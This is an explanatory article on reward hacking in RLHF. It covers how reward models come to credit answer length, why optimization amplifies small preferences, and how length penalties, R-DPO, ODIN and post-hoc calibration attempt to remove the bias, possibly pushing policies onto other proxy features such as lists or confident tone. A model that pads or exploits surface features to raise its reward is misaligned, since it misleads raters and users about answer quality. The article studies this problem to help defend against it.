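# Length and style exploits in RLHF, and whether they change form after length controls

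## How a learned reward shapes a model's answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any answer. Further training then raises the scores of the language model's answers. The score is a proxy for quality, but some features of an answer can raise it without making the answer better. Length is the best-known example, and models trained this way often write more than the question needs. Developers have responded with length penalties, reward models that separate length from quality, and leaderboards that correct for length.

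A model can answer the question "At what temperature does water boil at sea level?" with "100 °C, or 212 °F." It can also restate the question, give the same two figures in a full sentence and then repeat them, which adds no information. If the reward model gives the padded answer a higher score, training makes padding more common. If a developer then corrects the score so that padding no longer raises it, but the reward model still slightly favors bulleted lists or a confident tone, training may make those features more common instead.

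### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models rest on a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to one prompt. The probability that a person prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the padded answer scores 1.4 and the short one 1.0, the gap is 0.4. σ(0.4) is about 0.60, so the model predicts that 60 people in 100 will pick the padded answer. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a gap of 2 gives 88.

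Training the reward model uses this formula in reverse, estimating rewards from annotators' choices. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method, which adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the recorded pairs. If 60 of 100 annotators chose the padded answer, the best-fitting reward gap is log(60/40), or about 0.41.

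The data show which answer each annotator chose, but not why. One annotator may pick the longer answer because it contains a fact that the shorter one lacks, and another because it looks thorough, but both choices are recorded the same way. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) connects this to a known limit on learned rewards, which is that many different reward functions explain the same comparisons. As a result, a feature that merely accompanies quality can be impossible to tell apart from one that contributes to it.

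### The training objective and its optimum

The language model in training is called the policy, because it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every answer y to a prompt x. If training did nothing except maximize the average reward, the best policy would give the single top-scoring answer every time. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the same model as it stood before this stage. The quantity to maximize is

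average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty, and a smaller β allows more optimization. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring ones.

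This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Substituting this π* into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The policy has no influence on the first term. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*.

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds of the padded answer by e^4, about 55. The value of β means little by itself, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies, because the sizes of the reward gaps differ. This matters for any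 correction to the reward.

### PPO, GRPO, DPO and best-of-N

The formula for the optimum describes where training is headed. Several methods push a model in that direction.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a general reinforcement learning method that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues tested on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). It limits each update by removing any gain from pushing the ratio of new to old probability outside a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. On language models, PPO usually applies the KL penalty at every token (a word or piece of a word). Another network, the value model, predicts the reward, and updates make outputs that did better than predicted more likely.

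*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in that work), subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes the above-average answers more probable. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO, because its training signal depends entirely on how an answer's reward compares with the others in its group.

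Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, does not train a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives β log(π / π_ref) plus a term that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The policy can therefore learn directly from the preference pairs. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly where the policy's implied ranking is wrong.

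In best-of-N, the model writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest reward, so the policy needs no training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use an exact expression for how far this moves the output from the original policy, KL = log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. They also found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL than best-of-N for a comparable gain, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

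### Proxy features and reward hacking

A proxy feature is a surface property of an answer, such as its length or the number of lists in it, that the reward model rewards beyond its contribution to quality. A longer answer sometimes contains more, which justifies some extra reward, so only the reward beyond that is a fault. Lamparth and colleagues use a stricter notion, the spurious feature, which has no bearing on the expected true reward once the prompt and the other listed features are fixed. They concede that length may not meet this definition, because it often carries some real information about quality.

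Reward hacking means raising the learned reward while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls. Formal definitions differ. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) defines a proxy as unhackable if increasing its expected value can never decrease the expected true reward. Across all stochastic policies, meaning those that can choose actions at random, this condition holds only if one of the two reward functions is constant.

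Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base their definition of reward hacking on how designers pick proxies in practice. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward below what that base policy achieved. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for traffic flow among ordinary drivers, but it may not remain one when an algorithm maximizes it. A model that pads its answers while also improving them has not hacked its reward under this definition, but the broader definition used here still counts the part of the reward that comes from padding as hacking.

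Gao and colleagues measured this breakdown by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller proxy models on those labels and then optimized against the proxies. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the gold score followed d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and a and b are fitted constants, so it peaked at d = a/(2b). In that setup, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score available at a given distance from the starting policy and worked much like stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also describes DPO-type methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold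 score.

### How a small preference becomes a large habit

The optimal policy weights each answer by an exponential of its reward, so even small preferences matter. Suppose the reference policy writes padded and short answers equally often, and the reward model reproduces the annotators' preferences exactly. The formula then gives these shares of padded answers after training.

| Annotators who prefer padding | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
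|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1 the policy matches the annotators' preferences, but at β = 0.1 it gives the longer answer almost every time, even though only 60% of annotators prefer it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this effect preference collapse in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They point out that with no KL penalty, even a 51–49 split leads the policy to give the majority's answer every time. This amplification happens even if the reward scores represent the annotators' preferences perfectly. In practice they do not, and Xiao and colleagues allow that a β other than 1 can then do some good by rescaling an overconfident reward.

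The result also depends on how often the reference policy pads its answers. If it pads only one in ten, the 60–40 preference at β = 0.1 brings padding to about 86% instead of 98%. If it never pads, the formula leaves padding at zero.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version. Their subject is flattery and agreement, but the theorem covers any property of an answer that one can measure. For a property that is either present or absent, let p be its share under the reference policy, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(r/β) over answers with and without it. (Their own β is the inverse of the one used here.) Optimization changes the share by

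p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

The property spreads exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. Under light optimization, this happens when answers with the property have the higher average reward. Under heavy optimization, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores, and a few extreme answers can reverse the direction. So a property that looks harmless based on average reward may still spread if optimization is strong enough.

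Some methods also discard the size of the reward gap. Best-of-N uses only the ranking. If half of all samples are padded, content is equal and padding raises the score even slightly, the winner of four samples is padded 94% of the time. GRPO has a similar effect when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of equally good answers, half of them padded, the padded ones receive +1 and the short ones −1, whether the raw gap was 0.4 or 0.01. In a real group the answers also differ in quality, which reduces the share of the signal that comes from padding.

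### The claim under test

Lamparth and colleagues put the worry in one sentence: "removing a feature from the reward does not remove the pressure to exploit it." They call the resulting failure reward bias substitution. A related idea comes from a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, who argue that optimization favours surface features because producing them is cheaper than reasoning better. Together these suggest a picture of training as a search that moves from one exploit to the next. Spelled out, the claim has five premises:

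1. Reward models credit length beyond what it adds to quality.
2. Length controls remove that credit.
3. Other features still earn credit they do not deserve.
4. The policy shifts onto those features because of the control.
5. It shifts first onto the cheapest one, meaning the feature that buys the most reward for the least departure from the reference policy.

The fourth premise could be false even if the first three are true. If the reward is the sum of quality, a bonus for length and a bonus for lists, then in the optimum each bonus becomes a separate factor multiplying the reference probability. Removing the length bonus leaves the factor for lists unchanged. If length, lists and quality vary independently under the reference policy, lists will be as common after the correction as before it. The reward favored lists too much all along, and readers may simply notice them once the padding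 is gone.

Correcting the reward for length can also change how often a model writes lists, if the two features are linked. When long answers tend to contain more lists, removing the reward for length makes lists rarer. The same correction makes a feature more common if it tends to accompany short answers, as a blunt and unhedged tone might. The effect also depends on how the developer runs the training. With β fixed, the factor for lists does not change. But if the developer trains until the policy has moved a set distance from the reference, less of that distance goes into padding, so the policy moves further toward every feature that still earns a bonus.

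## Why reward models favour long answers

Early RLHF researchers noticed that answers grew longer during training, but mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way To Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from length. Their results are the main early evidence that reward models credit length beyond what it adds to quality.

### Reward gains at equal length

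The team trained reward models on three public datasets and used PPO to optimize a 7-billion-parameter Llama model against each reward model. WebGPT contains 19,600 human judgements of long answers to open questions. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange and treats the answer with more upvotes as preferred. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies that no person judged. A language model wrote both replies, one of them under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and the dataset labels that reply as worse.

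Answers became longer in all three settings. Longer answers also scored higher, so PPO could have raised the reward just by making the model write more. To check this, the team grouped answers by length into 20-token buckets and compared the average reward before and after training within each bucket. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bucket, is the reward gained at fixed length. The rest of the gain comes from a shift toward longer answers.

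| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Reward gain at fixed length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Fixed-length share of the gain | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| The same share with a stronger KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain in reward came from longer answers, but Stack is an exception. Singhal and colleagues suggest this is because its answers were already close to the length limit before PPO, and because technical questions may depend more on features other than length.

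One weakness of the WebGPT figure of 2% is that PPO lengthened the answers so much that few buckets held answers from both before and after training. The team therefore repeated the comparison with a KL coefficient of 0.12 instead of 0.04, which kept the policy closer to its original lengths. The fixed-length share on WebGPT rose to 15%, which is still small.

More broadly, this method credits length with any reward that comes from other qualities of longer answers. One WebGPT question is which of four mixtures a strong magnet can separate. Before PPO, the model wrongly chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, and added a paragraph on the other options. If longer answers are also more often correct, the comparison counts the reward for correctness as reward for length.

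### A reward for length alone

In a second experiment, the team replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores content:

R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|.

The reward peaks at 1 when the answer is exactly L tokens long. The target L was 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD, so a 78-token answer on WebGPT would earn 0.5 whatever its content. Twelve simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, then compared the resulting answers with those of the starting model on 500 new prompts per dataset. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won and its average answer length in tokens.

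| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of 8 samples, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

On three datasets, reward models trained on thousands of comparisons did little or no better than a reward based only on token count. On WebGPT, the learned reward gained eight points over an even split, and the length-only reward gained six. On the other two datasets, the length-only reward did as well as the learned reward or slightly better.

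The simulated annotators may favour length themselves, but that does not explain all the results. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight samples produced longer answers than training on length did, and those answers lost slightly more often than they won. Removing the KL penalty also made answers longer and less successful on WebGPT and RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive filler, which the starting model would rarely write, so the policy reaches the target length by describing things more fully. If so, the experiment still reflects badly on the reward models, but it does not show that the extra text was filler, and training on length alone may have improved some answers.

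### How closely reward follows length

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found the same tendency in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless (HH) comparisons. They scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on these data, and the longer ones tended to score higher. The correlation between reward and length was 0.39 for a reward model based on BLOOMZ, 0.28 for one based on LLaMA and 0.18 for one based on Alpaca.

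Singhal and colleagues found much higher correlations between length and reward, at 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The difference may come partly from method, since they compared eight answers to the same prompt, while Shen and colleagues used a whole evaluation set. The content of the data probably matters too. HH comparisons cover harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and a short refusal is often the most harmless reply. When Singhal's team trained a reward model on harmlessness alone, the correlation was about −0.3 and PPO did not lengthen the answers. The preference for length therefore depends on which qualities the comparisons reward.

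A correlation on a fixed set of answers is also a poor predictor of how much training will lengthen answers. In the HH experiments of Shen and colleagues, PPO lengthened Alpaca's answers by 34%, LLaMA's by 7% and BLOOMZ's by 2%, the opposite of their ranking by correlation. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and they differed in other ways, but the correlation clearly does not determine the outcome by itself.

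The KL penalty also affects output length. On a summarization task, where outputs should be short, PPO without a KL penalty produced summaries more than four times as long as PPO with β = 0.05. GPT-4 preferred the penalized model's summaries 58% of the time.

### Where the preference comes from

One source of the bias is the preference data. In the datasets that Singhal and colleagues used, the longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of pairs on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports 58% for its HH test set. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) found that chosen answers were generally longer than rejected ones across 14 widely used preference datasets.

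Optimization magnifies even mild imbalances like these. If a reward model learned only the length skew in WebGPT, the optimal policy at a KL coefficient of 0.04 would multiply the odds of the longer answer by about 300, although real training runs stop short of that optimum.

Annotators contribute to reward models' bias towards long answers. Shen and colleagues treat length as a confounder because it accompanies the content people care about and may also sway their choice directly by making an answer look thorough. According to *ODIN* (2024), a paper on separating length from quality in the reward, a verbose, well-formatted but less helpful answer can deceive even human evaluators.

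Human judgement cannot be the whole explanation, though. No human labelled the RLCD pairs, yet RLCD has the largest length imbalance of the three datasets, presumably because a model told to be unhelpful writes less.

Padding also seems to influence reward models more than people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers, strengthening one surface feature while keeping the rest as constant as possible. In one example, a short sentence listing three benefits of exercise became several times as long but listed the same three benefits. Preference models picked the wordier version in about 60% of pairs. The paper covered five features, including length, jargon and vagueness. On average, the presence of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. These averages don't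 isolate the human reaction to length, but they suggest that reward models rely on surface cues more than people do.

The way reward models learn helps explain the gap. Singhal and colleagues tracked each training pair over several passes through the data and recorded how far the model scored the preferred answer above the rejected one. For most pairs this margin stayed near zero, meaning the model learned little from them. In most pairs with large positive margins, the preferred answer was longer. When the model was confidently wrong, it had usually scored a longer, rejected answer higher. Length is easy to detect and predicts the preferred answer slightly more often than not, so a model that learns little else from the data comes to depend on it.

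WebGPT, the dataset where the pattern was clearest, fits this account. Its reward model matched held-out human choices only 61.5% of the time, about six percentage points better than always choosing the longer answer. WebGPT was also the dataset on which PPO gained least at fixed length.

Skewed data does not seem to be the only cause, since balancing the data on RLCD lowered the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62. Reward model size does not seem to explain it either, since a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, was only slightly more accurate. Answers can also get longer without PPO. DPO raised average length from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. The preference can also reverse, as several newer reward models penalize verbosity in the tests reported in *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026).

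### Length as information

The main objection to calling all this a bias is that longer answers often deserve to win. Singhal and colleagues themselves allow that length may be a legitimate thing to optimize, because it can go with informativeness. Hu and colleagues turned the objection into a model of preference with two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

Desirability is the probability that a judge accepts the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, estimated with conditional entropy, which measures how unpredictable the text is given the question. Longer answers tend to contain more information, so on this account length affects preference mainly through information mass.

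They tested the two parts separately, using GPT-4 both to write answers and to judge them. Pasting the same answer three times triples its length without adding information, and the tripled answers lost to the originals more often than they won, as did answers full of broad, unrelated detail. When they asked only for more or less detail, detailed answers beat ordinary ones and ordinary ones beat concise ones.

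Hu and colleagues found that ten common reward models all scored detailed answers highest and concise ones lowest. They present this as length bias, but their 25 human participants preferred the same order. Against GPT-4's ordinary answers, detailed answers won 61.6% of comparisons and concise ones only 10.8%.

Longer answers win more often only up to a point. The team asked GPT-4 for answers in different length ranges and compared them with its ordinary answers, which averaged about 364 words. The win rate was 21% for answers under 200 words and 71% for those of 600 to 800 words, then slipped to 67% at 800 to 1,000 words. Measured information was still rising, so the team attributes the drop to lower desirability, such as weaker consistency. Zhao and colleagues found a similar curve in reward models. Reward rises steeply with length among short answers, flattens among longer ones and sometimes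 falls slightly among the longest, so a penalty that subtracts the same amount for every word does not fit the curve.

The decomposition is imperfect because entropy measures how unpredictable a text is, and an irrelevant fact can be as unpredictable as a useful one. The decomposition can account for irrelevant detail only as low desirability, so much of what people mean by padding ends up in the part that is supposed to be independent of length. The experiments are still strong evidence that adding words and adding information affect preference differently.

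### When a longer answer deserves its reward

In one of Shen and colleagues' example prompts, a user has heard that stretching after waking is healthy, feels "a bit lost" and asks which stretches to do. A short reply might name only the hamstring, quadriceps and chest stretches. A much longer reply might also explain how to do each one, for instance that the hamstring stretch involves sitting with one leg straight and reaching for the toes. The user needs those instructions, so the longer reply deserves a higher reward.

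One question in WebGPT is why adults do not roll out of bed. Before PPO, the model answered in one 29-word sentence that adults have developed the muscle memory to stay still in their sleep. After PPO, it wrote about 175 words. The new answer also mentions muscle control, but it adds that falling out of bed could cause injury, which does not explain why people stay in. It then concludes that the matter is mostly one "of choice and comfort", which undercuts its initial explanation. Most of the added text does not help to answer the question, so any extra reward for this answer is a reward for padding.

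A control that treats length as pure noise can overcorrect, removing real information along with the bias. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the long stretching reply is truly worth 1.0 more than the short one, and the long bed answer is worth 0.1 less. The reward model adds an undeserved 0.5 to each long answer, so their leads become 1.5 and 0.4. The control should subtract 0.5. If it instead removes the whole average link between length and reward, it subtracts the average lead, 0.95. The stretching reply then leads by only 0.55, and the bed answer trails by 0.55 instead of 0.1. On a third question, where the longer answer deserves a lead of 0.3, the same bias and control would put it 0.15 behind.

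Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that this happens in practice because the value of length depends on the question. Someone who asks for an explanation suited to a five-year-old usually wants a fuller answer than someone who asks what makes garlic spicy. On WebGPT, their uncorrected reward model agreed with human choices 62.2% of the time, and two existing length corrections lowered that to 59.1% and 57.9%. In pairs the team classed as length-sensitive, where annotators favoured the longer response, the error rate rose from 19% to about 45%.

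These figures do not prove that the corrections removed anything of value. Zhao and colleagues point out that a reward model that always prefers the longer answer is right on every pair where annotators chose the longer one, and these pairs are the majority. A successful correction should therefore lose some accuracy on them. If annotators chose a longer answer because it looked thorough, a reward model that prefers the shorter one is marked wrong. Accuracy on ordinary preference data cannot distinguish this effect from a real loss of information, because the labels contain the annotators' bias too. Controlled pairs like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues are a better test because the two answers differ mainly in padding.

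## Removing the length reward during training

Developers can correct for length by subtracting a penalty from the reward, building the same penalty into the DPO loss, training a reward model that scores length separately, or adjusting the scores of a finished reward model. Each method needs an estimate of how much of a long answer's reward is undeserved, which preference data does not provide.

An invented example shows how the main controls differ. A user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Answer A is a short, correct tip, and B repeats that tip at three times the length. C is as long as B but gives full instructions, and D pads C with repetition. For length alone, the reward model gives B and C, at 150 words each, an undeserved 0.5 more than A, and it gives D, at 300 words, an undeserved 0.7 more. Only differences between rewards affect training, so the table gives every score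 relative to A.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 50 | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| True quality | 0 | −0.10 | +0.60 | +0.50 |
| Raw reward | 0 | +0.40 | +1.10 | +1.20 |
| Penalty of 0.003 per word | 0 | +0.10 | +0.80 | +0.45 |
| Part of the reward uncorrelated with length | 0 | −0.06 | +0.64 | +0.05 |
| Reward minus the average at that length | 0 | −0.35 | +0.35 | 0 |

The raw reward makes two mistakes, both in favour of padding. It puts B above A and D above C.

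### A penalty on every word

The simplest control replaces the reward with

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · |y|,

where |y| is the length of the answer and λ is the charge per word or token. In the optimal policy, each extra word multiplies an answer's probability by e^(−λ/β). With β = 0.1, a charge of 0.003 per word cuts the factor by which training multiplies B's odds against A from about 55 to 2.7.

The penalty puts C back above D, but B still beats A. Removing B's whole bonus would require a λ of 0.005, which would put D below A even though D's instructions are much better. The penalty doesn't change the rest of the reward, so C keeps its full 0.7 lead over B, which has the same length, and any undeserved bonus for bulleted lists would also remain.

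The right λ also depends on the scale of the rewards, which differs between reward models. Singhal and colleagues therefore tied the penalty to the spread of the rewards:

R′ = R + (1 − len(y)/N) · σ.

Here N is a length that the policy should not exceed, and σ is a moving average of the standard deviation of rewards in a batch, so the penalty is σ/N per token. *ODIN* points out that the penalty needed to cancel the correlation between reward and length depends on how the two vary together as well as on the spread of the rewards, and that this relationship shifts as the policy changes during training. *ODIN* used a hand-tuned constant.

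### Mixed results from simple remedies

Singhal and colleagues tested the penalty and several other remedies on their three datasets. The table shows the average answer length in tokens and the share of comparisons won against ordinary PPO. A dash means there was no usable result, usually because the reward failed to rise during training.

| Remedy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 230 (50%) | 257 (50%) | 94 (50%) |
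| Starting model, no PPO | 100 (42%) | 203 (42%) | 59 (37%) |
| Length penalty | – | – | 72 (44%) |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
| Rescaled rewards | 128 (49%) | 249 (46%) | 82 (41%) |
| No updates on very long answers | 127 (48%) | – | – |
| Length-balanced preference data | – | 148 (57%) | 82 (44%) |
| Random pairing | 139 (49%) | 256 (58%) | 112 (44%) |

The length penalty worked on only one dataset. On RLCD it kept answers to 72 tokens, but they lost to ordinary PPO's answers more often than they won. Singhal's team tried variants, such as penalizing only tokens beyond a threshold, but these failed in similar ways. Stricter versions generally made training harder. None of the changes to PPO brought answers back to their original length, and all of them reduced the reward the policy reached.

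Changing the preference data produced the best single result and some of the worst. Balancing a dataset meant discarding pairs until, at any given difference in length, the longer answer was as likely to lose as to win. On Stack, the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat ordinary PPO. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data matched human choices only 52.6% of the time, barely above chance. Before balancing, the WebGPT reward model had learned little besides length, so removing the length signal left little else for it to use.

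Random pairing adds comparisons between an answer that lost its original comparison and a winning answer to a different question. It labels the first answer as better because that answer is on topic. Length predicts these labels poorly because losing answers tend to be slightly shorter. The method lowered the correlation between reward and length on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. On RLCD, however, the trained policy's answers grew from 94 tokens to 112 even though the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.43.

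### The same penalty in DPO

DPO has no separate reward from which to subtract anything, so the penalty has to enter through the loss. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the penalized objective

average reward − α · average length − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

and repeated the derivation behind DPO. Solving for the reward now adds α|y| to the usual DPO expression. For a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss becomes

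−log σ( β log[π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)] + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) ).

The last term is the only change R-DPO makes to DPO. When the chosen answer is longer, the term already accounts for part of the preference, so the policy learns less from that pair than it would if the chosen answer were shorter. With α = 0.01 and a difference of 100 tokens, the pair has a weight at the start of training of 0.27 if the longer answer won and 0.73 if the shorter one did, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO.

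Park's team tested this on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using Anthropic's HH dialogues and a set of Reddit summaries. Chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 80 tokens against 76 in HH. Ordinary DPO still produced answers about twice as long as those in the data, while R-DPO stayed much closer to the starting model.

At the same β, the penalty had no significant effect on win rates as judged by GPT-4, but it helped when the team compared policies with answers of similar length. A penalized policy with a small β wrote answers about as long as those of an unpenalized one with β = 0.5, and its win rate was close to 20% higher on HH and 15% higher on the summaries. The penalized policies in this comparison had also moved further from the reference policy, so the extra optimization changed something other than length. The higher win rates suggest that at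 least some of those changes improved the answers, although GPT-4 has its own biases and the experiment did not identify which features changed.

With ordinary DPO on HH, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data), and the win rate peaked at that point. The run with a length penalty kept improving for two epochs. It finished with a higher win rate, less than 40% of the KL divergence, and answers not much more than half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that length is an easy feature to exploit, and that blocking it leads the model to learn harder ones.

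However, the preference for length did not disappear. On answers from the preference data, the implicit reward, β log(π / π_ref), had little or no correlation with length, and under a strong penalty the correlation was negative. On answers that the trained policies wrote, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward, which an audit on the original dataset would have missed.

This pattern may arise partly because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. On a policy's own answers, the terms in that sum are positive on average, so longer answers tend to accumulate more reward. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues more generally that DPO's optimization is sensitive to length. It proposes LD-DPO, a variant that changes how the loss computes an answer's likelihood, and reports better performance with outputs 10% to 40% shorter.

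R-DPO needs an explicit formula for whatever it penalizes. Park and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore do nothing about exploits unrelated to verbosity.

### Two reward heads

A penalty corrects a biased reward after the reward model has learned it. ODIN tries to keep the bias out of the score in the first place. An ordinary reward model ends in a linear layer, or head, that turns its internal representation of an answer into one number. ODIN has two heads, which produce a quality reward r_Q and a length reward r_L. Their sum has to predict the annotators' choices:

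−log σ( r_Q(y_w) + r_L(y_w) − r_Q(y_l) − r_L(y_l) ).

A second loss determines which head learns what:

|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length),

where ρ is the Pearson correlation across a batch of answers. Minimizing it pushes the quality head towards zero correlation with length and the length head towards perfect correlation. A third loss makes the two heads' weight vectors perpendicular, and normalizing the weights prevents a trivial solution in which the quality head is zero. Once the reward model is ready, the developer discards the length head and trains the policy on r_Q alone.

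The fifth row of the table of invented answers shows the simplest split that meets this condition, which is to fit a straight line to the raw rewards as a function of length and keep the residuals. The order now matches true quality, with C first and B last. But D's lead over A has shrunk from 0.50 to 0.05, because the fit attributes to length reward that came from D's instructions. A trained quality head may divide the reward differently, but training also pushes it to discard any part of quality that rises with length.

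*ODIN* reports tests on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written and human-rated conversations, in which the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.45 to −0.03. Accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%, even though the longer answer was preferred in 66% of the test pairs. Accuracy dropped from 86.8% to 82.4% on pairs where people preferred the longer answer, and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% where they preferred the shorter one. The quality head still ranked most pairs wrongly when the shorter answer was preferred. Those pairs may be harder, but a correlation near zero across answers to many prompts also doesn't guarantee that the model is neutral about length when it compares two answers to the same prompt.

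To test the effect on policies, the team trained many versions with different settings and compared the best GPT-4 score at each average length. Policies trained with ODIN scored higher than the alternatives at every length from 210 tokens upward, with both PPO and a simpler algorithm called ReMax. The starting model averaged 220 tokens. A tuned length penalty also helped, but less. Eight college students then compared answers from ODIN policies and penalty-trained policies of similar average length, between 230 and 260 tokens. They preferred ODIN in every comparison, most clearly at 260 tokens, and shorter answers cannot explain this because the lengths matched.

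ODIN removes only the linear relationship with length that its second loss measures. The quality head can still reward lists or a confident tone if that reward does not rise or fall with length across the batch.

### Subtracting a fitted curve

Both controls so far require new training. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, instead correct the scores of an existing reward model. They assume that each reward is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

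r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(|y|).

Given a large set of scored answers, they estimate the average reward at every length and subtract it:

calibrated reward = r(x, y) − r̂(|y|).

The method computes r̂ by locally weighted regression. For each length, it fits a straight line to the nearby points, giving the closest points the most weight. It then reduces the weight of outliers and repeats the fit. The result is a smooth curve that can rise, flatten or fall. Calibrating 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

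The last row of the table subtracts from each raw reward the average for answers of the same length. The raw rewards at 150 words average 0.75, so B ends at −0.35 and C at +0.35. A and D are the only answers of their length, so both end at zero. In practice, thousands of answers determine the curve, so a single answer would not cancel itself out. The tie between A and D still illustrates how calibration can overcorrect. The method assumes that answers of different lengths have the same true quality on average. This fails for at least some tasks, since the human participants in Hu and colleagues' study preferred detailed answers to concise ones.

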